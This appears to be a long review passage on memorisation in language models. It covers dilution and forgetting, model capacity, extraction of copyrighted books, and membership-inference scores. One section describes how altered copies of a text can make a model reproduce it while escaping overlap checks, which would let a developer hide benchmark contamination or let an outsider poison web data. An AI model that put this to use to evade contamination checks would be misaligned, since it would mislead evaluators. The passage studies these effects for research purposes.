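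These results come from research papers and encyclopedia pages in one small model. Hubble covers the kinds of text that people worry about. Wei and colleagues trained models with Meta's Llama 3 architecture and 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one with texts of these kinds inserted into its training data.

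They chose the inserted texts to stand for three risks:

- For copyright, they used 1,000-character passages from out-of-copyright books and recent Wikipedia articles, and pairs of sentences with the same meaning, of which only one went into the corpus.
- For privacy, they used invented biographies that give a person's birthplace, university, email address and identification number, along with European court records and chat logs.
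- For benchmark contamination, they used questions with their correct answers from tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

The researchers assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. They first removed the 7,540 web corpus documents that matched an inserted text, so the copy counts are nearly exact. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

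The trace grew with the number of copies in much the same way for all three kinds of text. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a test that ranks texts by their likelihood could barely tell inserted texts from held-out ones after a single copy. After 64 copies it separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996 for book passages, biographies and MMLU questions. At 16 copies the results still varied by kind of text, with an AUC of 0.73 for passages from little-read books, 0.86 for MMLU questions and 0.90 for biographies. The curves look different from the straight line in the OLMo 2 experiment because the AUC cannot exceed 1, and because a test starts to work only once the trace is large compared with the differences between texts.

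This is the best evidence so far for treating the three problems as one. Earlier comparisons set a copyright study of one model beside a privacy study of another. Here one model trained on copyright, privacy and benchmark texts in the same run, with copies assigned at random, and the number of copies mattered far more than which risk a text represented. Mixing the texts could have distorted the result, for example if heavily repeated test questions had changed how well the model retained biographies. To check, the researchers trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with the texts for only one risk. Each model behaved like the one trained on all three when tested on its own kind of text.

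The similarity holds for exact copies but not for paraphrases. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies and MMLU questions, using a different paraphrase for each copy. In the easiest test, a model was given a biography with one detail missing and had to pick that detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model picked the right detail every time after training on exact copies and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. The models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions answered the original questions no better than chance.

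One likely reason is that the researchers accepted a paraphrased biography only if it contained every detail of the original, so the email address or university appeared word for word in each version. That fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that near-copies add to memorisation mainly through the tokens they share. The details that matter for privacy often survive rewording, but a paraphrased benchmark question in the corpus may leave no useful trace, at least in models of this size.

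### Larger corpora and larger models

The training data for the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token Hubble models contained the same inserted texts, each in the same number of copies. In the models trained on 500 billion tokens, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every measure. A password that appears once is therefore more likely to be memorised from a small corpus than from a large one. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and recommend that developers use it in addition to removing duplicates.

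In a larger corpus, each text makes up a smaller share of the training data, and the model trains on more other text after seeing each copy. The Hubble experiment doesn't show which change matters more, because the 500-billion-token models also went through more updates than the 100-billion-token models (238,500 against 48,000). Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble training run, so if dilution continues at that scale, a single copy should leave less trace in Llama 3 than in the Hubble models.

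Larger models retain more of their training text. At every number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 500 billion tokens. The smaller model needed 256 copies of a book passage to reach the near-perfect separation that the larger one reached with 64. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* had found the same effect in Pythia, an open family of models, where memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The pattern over the course of training was stable enough across sizes to predict memorisation in large models from small ones, so a developer could estimate the risk before paying for a large run.

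Models with the same number of parameters can memorise different amounts. Wei and colleagues also trained models of about 1.2 billion parameters with 8, 16 and 32 layers, narrowing the deeper ones to keep the total constant. The deeper models memorised slightly more.

Developers can choose the sizes of the model and the corpus, but in practice the two tend to grow together. A larger model trained on a larger corpus may retain more or less of a given text than its predecessor, depending on whether the model or the corpus grew faster.

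### Forgetting

Banaei and colleagues concluded that OLMo 2 forgot some of what it saw during mid-training. They scored every document on 24 saved versions of the model, one roughly every 1,000 updates, and on the matching versions of the counterfactual. The results at the end of the stage had suggested no forgetting, because documents inserted near the start showed as large a contrast as documents inserted near the end, even though up to 45 billion tokens of other text had followed the early ones.

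Before a document's copy appeared in training, the document's contrast with its partner stayed within 0.0011 of zero. The contrast jumped when the copy arrived, then began to fall. Across all documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Both models trained on the same data after the copy, so the decline came from later training overwriting the trace, not from the counterfactual model catching up.

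Earlier copies left a larger trace, but a smaller share of it survived. Copies from the first 4,000 updates reached an average peak of 0.0843 nats per token and had kept 21% of it by the end, while copies from after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 and kept 82%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.018 in both cases. Early copies peaked higher because the learning rate was still high, but their traces had more time to fade. The learning rate fell to zero over the stage in such a way that these two effects nearly cancelled, so the finished model shows almost no effect of timing.

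The percentages are upper bounds on the share of the trace that survived. The first version of the model saved after a copy came on average 495 updates later, when some of the trace had already gone, so the true peak was higher than the measured one.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch. For 24 of them, they replaced one row of a single 256-row batch with text that contained a 194-token passage. They did this at update 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate was at its peak. These 24 models learned the passage from this one exposure and then lost it.

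Their weights remained different, however. By the end of training, the change had moved a model's weights away from those of its unaltered twin by up to 44% of the distance between two models trained with different random seeds. Most of this movement had happened by the middle of training. A single text can thus have a lasting effect on a model's weights even if the model does not retain the text.

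Hubble's timing experiment seems at first to contradict the OLMo 2 result. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, even those with 256 copies. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The researchers therefore advise developers to place sensitive data early.

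The likely explanation is again the learning rate. In Hubble it falls to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero, and it is still at about a quarter of the peak when the last quarter of training begins. Late copies can therefore change the weights considerably, and little training follows to undo the change. *Unmasking the Secret Code* compares schedules directly by planting codes in the fine-tuning data of four models that handle both images and text. For every model and random seed, codes presented late scored lower than early ones on the exposure metric for planted strings when the learning rate fell, and higher when it stayed constant.

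The cancellation in OLMo 2 thus comes from its learning-rate schedule. Placing sensitive data early should help where the learning rate stays fairly high to the end. Moving a document from the end of OLMo 2's mid-training to the start would have gained almost nothing. Moving it back into the earlier pretraining might have helped more, but Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat that stage to test this.

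Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments hidden in the data of a single run. They too found that the likelihood of a batch jumped immediately after the model trained on it, and that the model then lost much of the gain. In another experiment, they added a pattern of random noise to the model's internal representation of certain training texts, which let them test for those texts later. Texts marked late in the run were easier to detect. The learning rate fell to zero only over the last tenth of training, so most late texts still arrived while it was high.

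Models forget some of what they memorise, but the reasons are less certain. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced how each part of training changed the Pythia models' predictions on memorised passages. Memorisation occurred when the adjustments from different tokens of a passage pointed the same way. For passages with many copies in the corpus, adjustments from other training data often pointed in a different direction and undid part of the learning, which explains why such passages need so many copies. Rare passages were less affected. The lower layers were most involved in both memorising and forgetting.

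### Post-training

Most of the trace left by documents inserted once survived post-training in a test by Banaei and colleagues. They put both the model with the inserted documents and the counterfactual through OLMo 2's official post-training, with the same data in the same order. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the contrast for these documents from +0.0221 to +0.0155, or 70% of its earlier value. The contrast rose to +0.0199 after preference optimisation and was +0.0196, or 89% of its value before post-training, after the reinforcement learning that produced the released assistant.

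Individual pairs changed much more than the average did. The correlation between a pair's contrast before and after post-training was only 0.32, so the documents with the clearest traces at the end were often not the ones that had them at the start. The spread between pairs also grew, from 0.0309 to 0.0355 nats per token, which makes a single document harder to identify. The evidence is therefore weaker for a single text, but almost as strong as before for a large collection. Developers cannot rely on ordinary post-training to remove a text from a model, though this recipe was not designed to do so, and methods designed for forgetting might do better.

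### How much a model can hold

Forgetting is unavoidable if a model has less room than its training data needs. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room with random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so any improvement in a model's predictions has to come from memorising the strings themselves. The researchers calculated how many bits the model saves:

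bits memorised = bits needed to write the strings without the model − bits needed with it.

The number of bits needed to encode the strings with the model is their base-2 negative log-likelihood. As GPT-2-type models were trained on more and more strings, the total number of bits they memorised grew and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 36,000 complete strings.

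Across models of different sizes, the researchers estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 when they doubled the storage for each parameter from 16 bits to 32. They regard the estimate as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and reports about 0.8 bits for another family of small models. The result evidently depends on the model and the task, and nobody has measured it directly in a model with billions of parameters.

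An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, can store only a small fraction of that text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If a token of ordinary prose takes about three bits to specify, the model would have room for roughly 10 billion tokens, or one in every 1,600, even if it stored nothing else. If it could use all 16 bits of every parameter, it would still have room for only about one token in 350.

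A similar calculation suggests that a typical text cannot leave even the small trace that Banaei and colleagues found. A contrast of 0.0221 nats is 0.032 bits per token. If each of the 4 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 1B's pretraining had left that much, the total would be about 128 billion bits. At 3.6 bits for each of its roughly 1.5 billion parameters, the model can store about 5.4 billion bits. The comparison is rough because the contrast and the capacity do not measure quite the same thing, but the total is more than 20 times the capacity, which leaves plenty of margin for error.

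Capacity also helps to explain the effects of dilution and model size in Hubble, since a model has more room per training token when it has more parameters and less when the corpus is larger. Morris and colleagues saw the same with ordinary web text. As the training set grew, memorisation of individual texts rose until the data exceeded the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to learn patterns that many texts share. They propose that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common.

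A model uses more of its limited capacity to memorise some passages than others. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more deduplicated web text than it could hold, and found that the passages it memorised best were mostly ones with rare words. Of the 20 most memorised, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one entire Japanese passage from a single token.

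## Does reproducing a text prove that the model was trained on it?

Writers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work often try to make the model reproduce it. If they succeed, they argue that the model must have memorised the text, and that it could have done so only by training on it. This argument appeals to outsiders because it requires no access to the training corpus.

The term "extraction" applies only to training texts, so calling a reproduced text "extracted" assumes, without showing, that it was in the corpus. An outsider observes only a completion, in which the model receives the start of a text and produces the rest. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two terms, and count a completion as extraction only if someone can show that the corpus contained the text. When nobody can check the corpus, it is difficult to know which completions justify concluding that the text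 was in it.

### Three measures of memorisation

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, prompts the model with the first 50 and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction, because a shorter match may be a common phrase.

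Greedy decoding gives a yes or no from a single attempt, whereas the users of a model mostly get randomly sampled text. Probabilistic extraction instead computes how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation. If the prompt is x₁, …, x₅₀ and the continuation is x₅₁, …, x₁₀₀, then

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉).

If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, p is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and the model will print the passage in about three of every five attempts. At 0.9 per token, p drops to about 0.005, or about one attempt in 200. At 0.5 it is below 10⁻¹⁵. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric average of about 87% per token. A single pass of the model over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so they did not have to sample any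 text.

Counterfactual memorisation asks how much the model owes to the text itself. Feldman and Zhang introduced the measure for classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to language models:

mem(x) = average of M(model trained with x, x) − average of M(model trained without x, x).

Here M is the share of the tokens in x that a model predicts correctly, and each average is taken over many models trained on random subsets of the data. If models trained with a passage predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 30%, then mem(x) is 0.5. Both groups would predict nearly every letter of the alphabet, so its mem(x) would be close to zero however reliably the models recited it. The within-pair contrast that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2 is the same kind of comparison, but it uses log-likelihood instead of accuracy and one training run instead of many.

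Of the three, only counterfactual memorisation distinguishes remembering a text from predicting it. It is also the only one an outsider can't compute, because it requires training more models.

### Why the measures disagree

Wei and colleagues compared log-likelihood and verbatim recall on the same Wikipedia passages in Hubble. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, passages that appeared four times had a significantly higher log-likelihood than passages left out of the corpus. Verbatim recall did not differ at four copies and began to differ only at 16.

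The gap arises because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose that training raises the probability of every token in a passage from 0.5 to 0.6. The log-likelihood per token rises by 0.18 nats, which is eight times the average effect of one copy in OLMo 2, and any comparison of groups would detect it. A 50-token continuation becomes about 9,000 times more likely, but its probability is still only about 8 × 10⁻¹², so in practice the model will never output it. Extraction can detect training only when nearly every token has become very likely.

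Two expert witnesses could therefore disagree about whether the model had memorised the passages with four copies, and each could be right by a different recognised measure. Wei and colleagues doubt that such numbers alone will help copyright debates much.

### Extraction from books

Copyright disputes concern particular books, so Cooper and colleagues measured extraction across the whole of each book. They moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They computed coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one continuation the model would generate with a probability above a chosen threshold.

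For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, coverage was about 96% at the 0.1% threshold, 91% at 1% and 43% at 50%. The last figure means that, for nearly half of the book, a 50-token prompt would produce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for the same model, but about 6% and 4% for models of similar size from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Averages hide such cases, because the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, the pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes all of these titles.

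Requiring an exact match misses copies with small changes, such as one altered comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, therefore estimated the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many such continuations to add up directly, since replacing two of 50 tokens allows more than a trillion variants. A reliable estimate from random samples can take about 100,000 samples per passage. They instead used beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the near-matches it finds gives a lower bound on the total, with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

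For example, Llama 1 13B had a 14% probability of producing the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but its greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so the standard test missed the passage. The near-matches together had a probability of at least 72%. In Llama 2 70B, accounting for near-matches raised 1,606 more passages of the novel above the 0.1% threshold. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero, sometimes only because of a space beside a dash.

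The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. Probabilistic extraction again used the 0.1% threshold:

| Measure | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Changing the definition of extraction thus quadruples the rate for the same model and passages. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, all of the rates stayed near zero.

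The book study had similar controls. Llama 3.1 70B gave no 50-token passage of *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel from 2025, a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The study also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 completed text in four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which contained widely copied quotations such as verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama. Those completions show that the quoted words were probably in Phi 4's training data, but they are not evidence that the book was.

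### Retraining a model without the texts it completed

Liu and colleagues filtered their corpus, as described earlier, to test whether a model that completes a text must have been trained on it. They first trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on the full corpus of educational web pages. When prompted with the first 25 tokens of each document, the model produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages, trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

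The new model still completed 40% of the passages. The researchers then applied stricter filters, down to shared runs of five tokens, and retrained the model each time.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Passages still completed |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 1.1% |

Model size made little difference. After exact filtering, the share was 48% for the smallest model (about 300 million parameters) and 40% to 41% for the three larger ones.

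Near-duplicates explain much of the 40%. One surviving passage came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the corpus also contained versions of it with some words left out or with "State" in lower case. Templates have the same effect. The genealogy site AncientFaces uses the same sentences for every surname, and the study-guide site Course Hero uses the same form of citation for every play and novel, so deleting one page leaves the others in the corpus.

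Some passages got through the stricter filters because their overlaps were shorter. After the 20-token filter, the new model could still complete the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land", presumably because copies with different capitals and punctuation share only short runs of tokens.

The passages that survived the five-token filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as the ten times table, lists of US states and presidents, the letters of the alphabet in a glossary's index, and repeated headings. The off-the-shelf GPT-2 XL, which had trained on different data, also completed a larger share of the survivors as the filter grew stricter, which suggests that any competent model could continue the remaining passages. The researchers searched the corpus for passages similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no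 case in which the model had composed a distinctive passage by itself.

The 40% figure is not the chance that a completion is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues started from passages that a small model could already complete at the opening of a web page, which favours boilerplate, and they required only 25 matching tokens, half the usual length. They removed the exact strings from the retrained model's corpus but left near-copies in, so it was a counterfactual model only for the exact strings. The experiment shows that a completed string may not have been in the training data in exactly that form. But when a model completes an unusual paragraph of prose, the experiment does little to weaken the conclusion that some close copy was there.

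### Datasets built to produce a completion

Because near-copies can be left in a corpus by accident, Liu and colleagues asked whether someone could produce them on purpose. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made 2,000 altered copies of each text that shared no long run of tokens with the original, and fine-tuned open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them.

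Most models could not put a text back together after training on 25-token pieces of it padded with random tokens. They did much better when the copies were whole but had random tokens substituted at random positions. Even the smallest model completed a target word for word after training on copies in which about half of the tokens were random, since each copy kept tokens that others had lost. Larger models did better under the same conditions, as they did with the random capital letters mentioned earlier.

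Under any match rule that depends on shared runs of text, a model's ability to complete a text therefore doesn't prove that the text was in its training data. A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark in this form, and a check for overlapping text would find nothing. An outsider might also plant altered copies of a novel on the web, so that a developer who never obtained the novel ends up with a model that recites it.

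Both tricks require the original text, so a completion still shows that the text reached the model by some route. Liu and colleagues report that they could not produce the effect with natural data. The constructed datasets therefore matter most where someone has a motive to deceive, and less to a novelist who finds that an ordinary commercial model reproduces her pages.

### Separating memory from prediction

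In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply to Liu and colleagues that near-duplicates of training text also count as training data. They treat a passage as part of the training data if the corpus contains any passage of the same length within a chosen number of edits. Under this looser rule, most of the 40% are no longer counterexamples. The predictable patterns still are, and so are the constructed datasets, where every copy may differ from the target in half of its tokens.

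A model can reproduce predictable text without having memorised it, so the researchers propose a matched comparison. They run the same test on texts that the model cannot have memorised, which shows how often predictability alone produces a match. A completion counts as evidence of memorisation only if the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives these controls. The researchers use the term "extraction" only after establishing memorisation, which implies that the text was in the training data.

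They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from pages dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. With ten-token continuations, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would be expected even if the model had never trained on the passages. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one control passage reproduced turned out to be in the training data.

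If half of the tested passages were in the training data, a passage with a ten-token match would have about an 80% chance of being in it, and a passage with a 50-token match would have at least a 95% chance.

The same comparison can set a threshold for probabilistic extraction. The researchers ranked the 5,000 control passages by probability and required a candidate to beat the fifth-highest, which limits false positives to about 0.1%. The threshold was about 0.0009% for 50-token continuations but 95% for ten-token ones, because the model gives some short phrases a probability near 100% whether or not it has memorised them. After subtracting false positives, the researchers estimated that the model had memorised 2.64% of the long continuations and 1.06% of the short ones, although the short ones had far higher probabilities.

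A prompt can also supply enough information for a model to reproduce a text it was not trained on. When the researchers asked the chat version of the model to repeat a passage word for word, it did so for 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the others. Another published method searches for an unusual prompt, shorter than the target text, that makes a model produce that text. With a slightly relaxed criterion, it worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

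*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books, but the result is disputed, partly because the method relies on short matches and revealing prompts. It gives a model a detailed plot summary of each excerpt, collects 100 attempts at writing the excerpt and marks every run of five or more words that also occurs anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 attempts, roughly 100 times as much text as the book. Cooper objects that phrases such as "two cups on the table" will turn up by chance in so much writing on the same plot. The method discards five-word runs that also appear in the summary, but the summary still steers the model towards the scene and its vocabulary.

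Cooper helped to develop the rival measure of coverage and so has a stake in the dispute, but the missing control is a serious gap. Running the same procedure on novels published after the models were trained would show how much of the 85 to 90% arises without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction.

The full copy of the first Harry Potter book doesn't have this weakness. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and then fed the model its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They otherwise added only the next chapter's heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The researchers supplied almost none of the text, so the rest had to come from the weights.

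If a model produces a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, this is therefore still strong evidence that something very close to the passage was in the training data. It does not show which source the passage came from, how many copies there were, or whether the rest of the work was present. Quotations on fan sites and in reviews could account for scattered passages from a famous novel, but they are very unlikely to account for 300 pages in order.

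### When a model does not reproduce a text

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence against membership than a successful one is for it. In the Wikipedia experiment, greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token training passages, so more than 99% of members failed the test, as did practically all non-members. If the prior probability of membership is 50%, a failure lowers it only to about 49.8%. Members are also likely to fail because a large model cannot store most of its training data.

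Some failures to reproduce a text come from the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. In the Hubble study, an attacker who already knew most of a biography could recover a missing detail far more often than one who had only the name.

Even the direction of the question can affect the result. Wei and colleagues had inserted chat logs into the training data under invented usernames, each written to fit a described personality. The 8-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing when it had to pick the right personality for a username from ten options, but when it had to pick the username for a personality, it was right up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

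Extraction can also fail because of the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cooper notes that such models seldom emit training data under the standard procedure. In earlier work, he and other researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on additional data through OpenAI's public interface, and it then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, a failed extraction would have reflected the chatbot training more than what the model had memorised.

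A model can also have memorised a passage that it would not reproduce in any realistic number of attempts. The matched-comparison study paired older books with newer ones by the same writer and removed quotations from older works. It counted a passage in the older book as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. On this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

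Most of the memorised text would take too many attempts to extract in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, someone could expect to extract about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that meet the threshold and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

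The percentages for single books are less certain than those for Wikipedia. One newer novel is a small sample of unmemorised prose, and the overlapping windows within it are not independent, so the researchers could not give a false-positive rate. A bestseller from 2003 has also had two decades of reviews, summaries and quotations online, which the newer novel lacks. Some of the difference in probability could come from training on those pages instead of the book.

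Finally, the model may no longer retain the text. The Hubble models did not retain inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. A better prompt would not have recovered these texts, because the finished models no longer gave them a higher likelihood than texts that had never been in the corpus.

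## Can a test on the model tell whether one document was used in training?

Extraction misses most training texts. A membership test can use weaker evidence, since any rise in a text's likelihood due to training counts. For a single document, however, the rise is usually too small to recognise, even with the best possible model for comparison. The main exceptions are short formulaic posts, curated mathematics problems and texts with many copies in the corpus.

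### Scores, thresholds and errors

A membership test uses a model's output to score a text, and the score should be higher for members (texts in the training data) than for non-members. The simplest score is the log-likelihood per token. The tester classifies every text that scores above a chosen threshold as a member. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe this scheme in *SoK*, a review of the field. Most of the tests they reviewed apply to sequences of at most 256 tokens, which are often excerpts from longer documents. They count a sequence as a member if it appears word for word in a training document.

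The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a pair of rates describes the test at only one threshold. The AUC covers all thresholds, and equals the share of member and non-member pairs in which the member scores higher. Suppose that four members score 9, 6, 4 and 3, and four non-members score 7, 3.5, 2 and 1. The member scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But to flag no non-members, the threshold must be at least 7, and the test then flags at most one of the four members.

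A test can have a respectable AUC yet identify few members confidently. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should instead report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They found that most earlier tests did badly by that standard. Work on language models usually fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, where random guessing catches 1% of members.

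### Why overfitting should give members away

The theory behind these tests predates large language models. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model on items drawn at random from a population, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the tester a training item or a fresh item from the same population. The tester, who has access to the model, guesses which it is. The membership advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

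Suppose the model's loss (its error on an item) always lies between 0 and some limit B, and the tester answers "non-member" with a probability of loss ÷ B. The tester then gives this answer for fresh items with an average probability of their average loss divided by B, and likewise for training items. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage = (average loss on fresh items − average loss on training items) ÷ B.

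The difference in brackets is the generalisation error, the standard measure of overfitting. If a classifier mislabels 2% of its training items and 12% of fresh ones, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the advantage is 0.10. The tester calls an item a member whenever the model labels it correctly, which flags 98% of members and 88% of non-members. Overfitting does reveal something about membership here, but the test wrongly flags too many non-members to support an accusation.

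Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model can reveal which items it was trained on without overfitting. Their training procedure uses a secret key to turn each training item into an artificial item with a random-looking answer, and trains on both. Anyone with the key can query the model with the artificial item and tell almost perfectly whether the original was in the training set. The model still does nearly as well on fresh data as one trained normally. The same paper shows that differential privacy, which limits how much any one item can affect the trained model, also limits the attacker's advantage. With privacy parameter ε, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε is 0.1.

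The result on overfitting is the formal basis for the view that memorisation, inflated scores and successful membership tests are one phenomenon, since all three seem to follow when a model does better on its training data than on new data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) supports the link for classifiers, reporting that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks the success of LiRA, one of the strongest known tests. The same theory predicts that tests on pretrained language models will be weak. Developers usually pass through the corpus once, and it is far too large for the model to store, so the model does only slightly better on training texts than on comparable new ones.

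### The scores in use

Write ℓₜ for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token t of a text with T tokens. The common scores, as Banaei and colleagues define them, are:

- **Loss:** (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) ÷ T, which is the log-likelihood per token.
- **zlib ratio:** (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) ÷ the number of bytes the text takes up after compression with the program zlib.
- **Min-K%:** the average of the lowest K% of the ℓₜ.
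- **Min-K%++:** the average of the lowest K% of (ℓₜ − μₜ) ÷ σₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the average and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens the model considers possible at that point.
- **Reference ratio:** the loss score under the target model minus the loss score under a reference model.
- **LiRA (likelihood-ratio attack):** the probability of the observed score among models trained with the text ÷ its probability among models trained without it.

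The zlib ratio uses how well a text compresses to correct for repetition, which makes a text easy to predict even if it was not in the training data. Shi and colleagues based Min-K% on the hypothesis that a text the model has not trained on contains a few very surprising words and a training text contains fewer. Min-K%++ adjusts for positions where any word would be surprising.

The phrase "sells seventy rolls before noon", from the bakery question, shows how the scores differ. The numbers are invented, each word counts as one token, and σₜ is 1.5 throughout.

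| Token | Probability | ℓₜ | μₜ | (ℓₜ − μₜ) ÷ σₜ | Probability under reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sells | 5% | −3.00 | −3.5 | +0.34 | 5% |
| seventy | 0.5% | −5.30 | −5.0 | −0.20 | 0.2% |
| rolls | 60% | −0.51 | −1.6 | +0.73 | 55% |
| before | 4% | −3.22 | −2.2 | −0.68 | 3% |
| noon | 50% | −0.69 | −1.8 | +0.74 | 50% |

The ℓₜ of the five tokens sum to −12.72, so the loss score, their mean, is −2.54. The phrase compresses to about 36 bytes, and dividing the sum by that size gives a zlib ratio of −0.35. With K at 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely token, "seventy", and gives −5.30. Min-K%++ uses "before" instead, because almost any number would have been unlikely in the position of "seventy", and gives −0.68.

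To interpret any of these four figures, the tester needs the scores of comparable non-members. The reference ratio has a more natural zero point, since it is zero when both models give the document the same loss score. The reference model's loss score is −2.80, so the ratio is +0.26, about what a dozen copies of a research paper added in OLMo 2.

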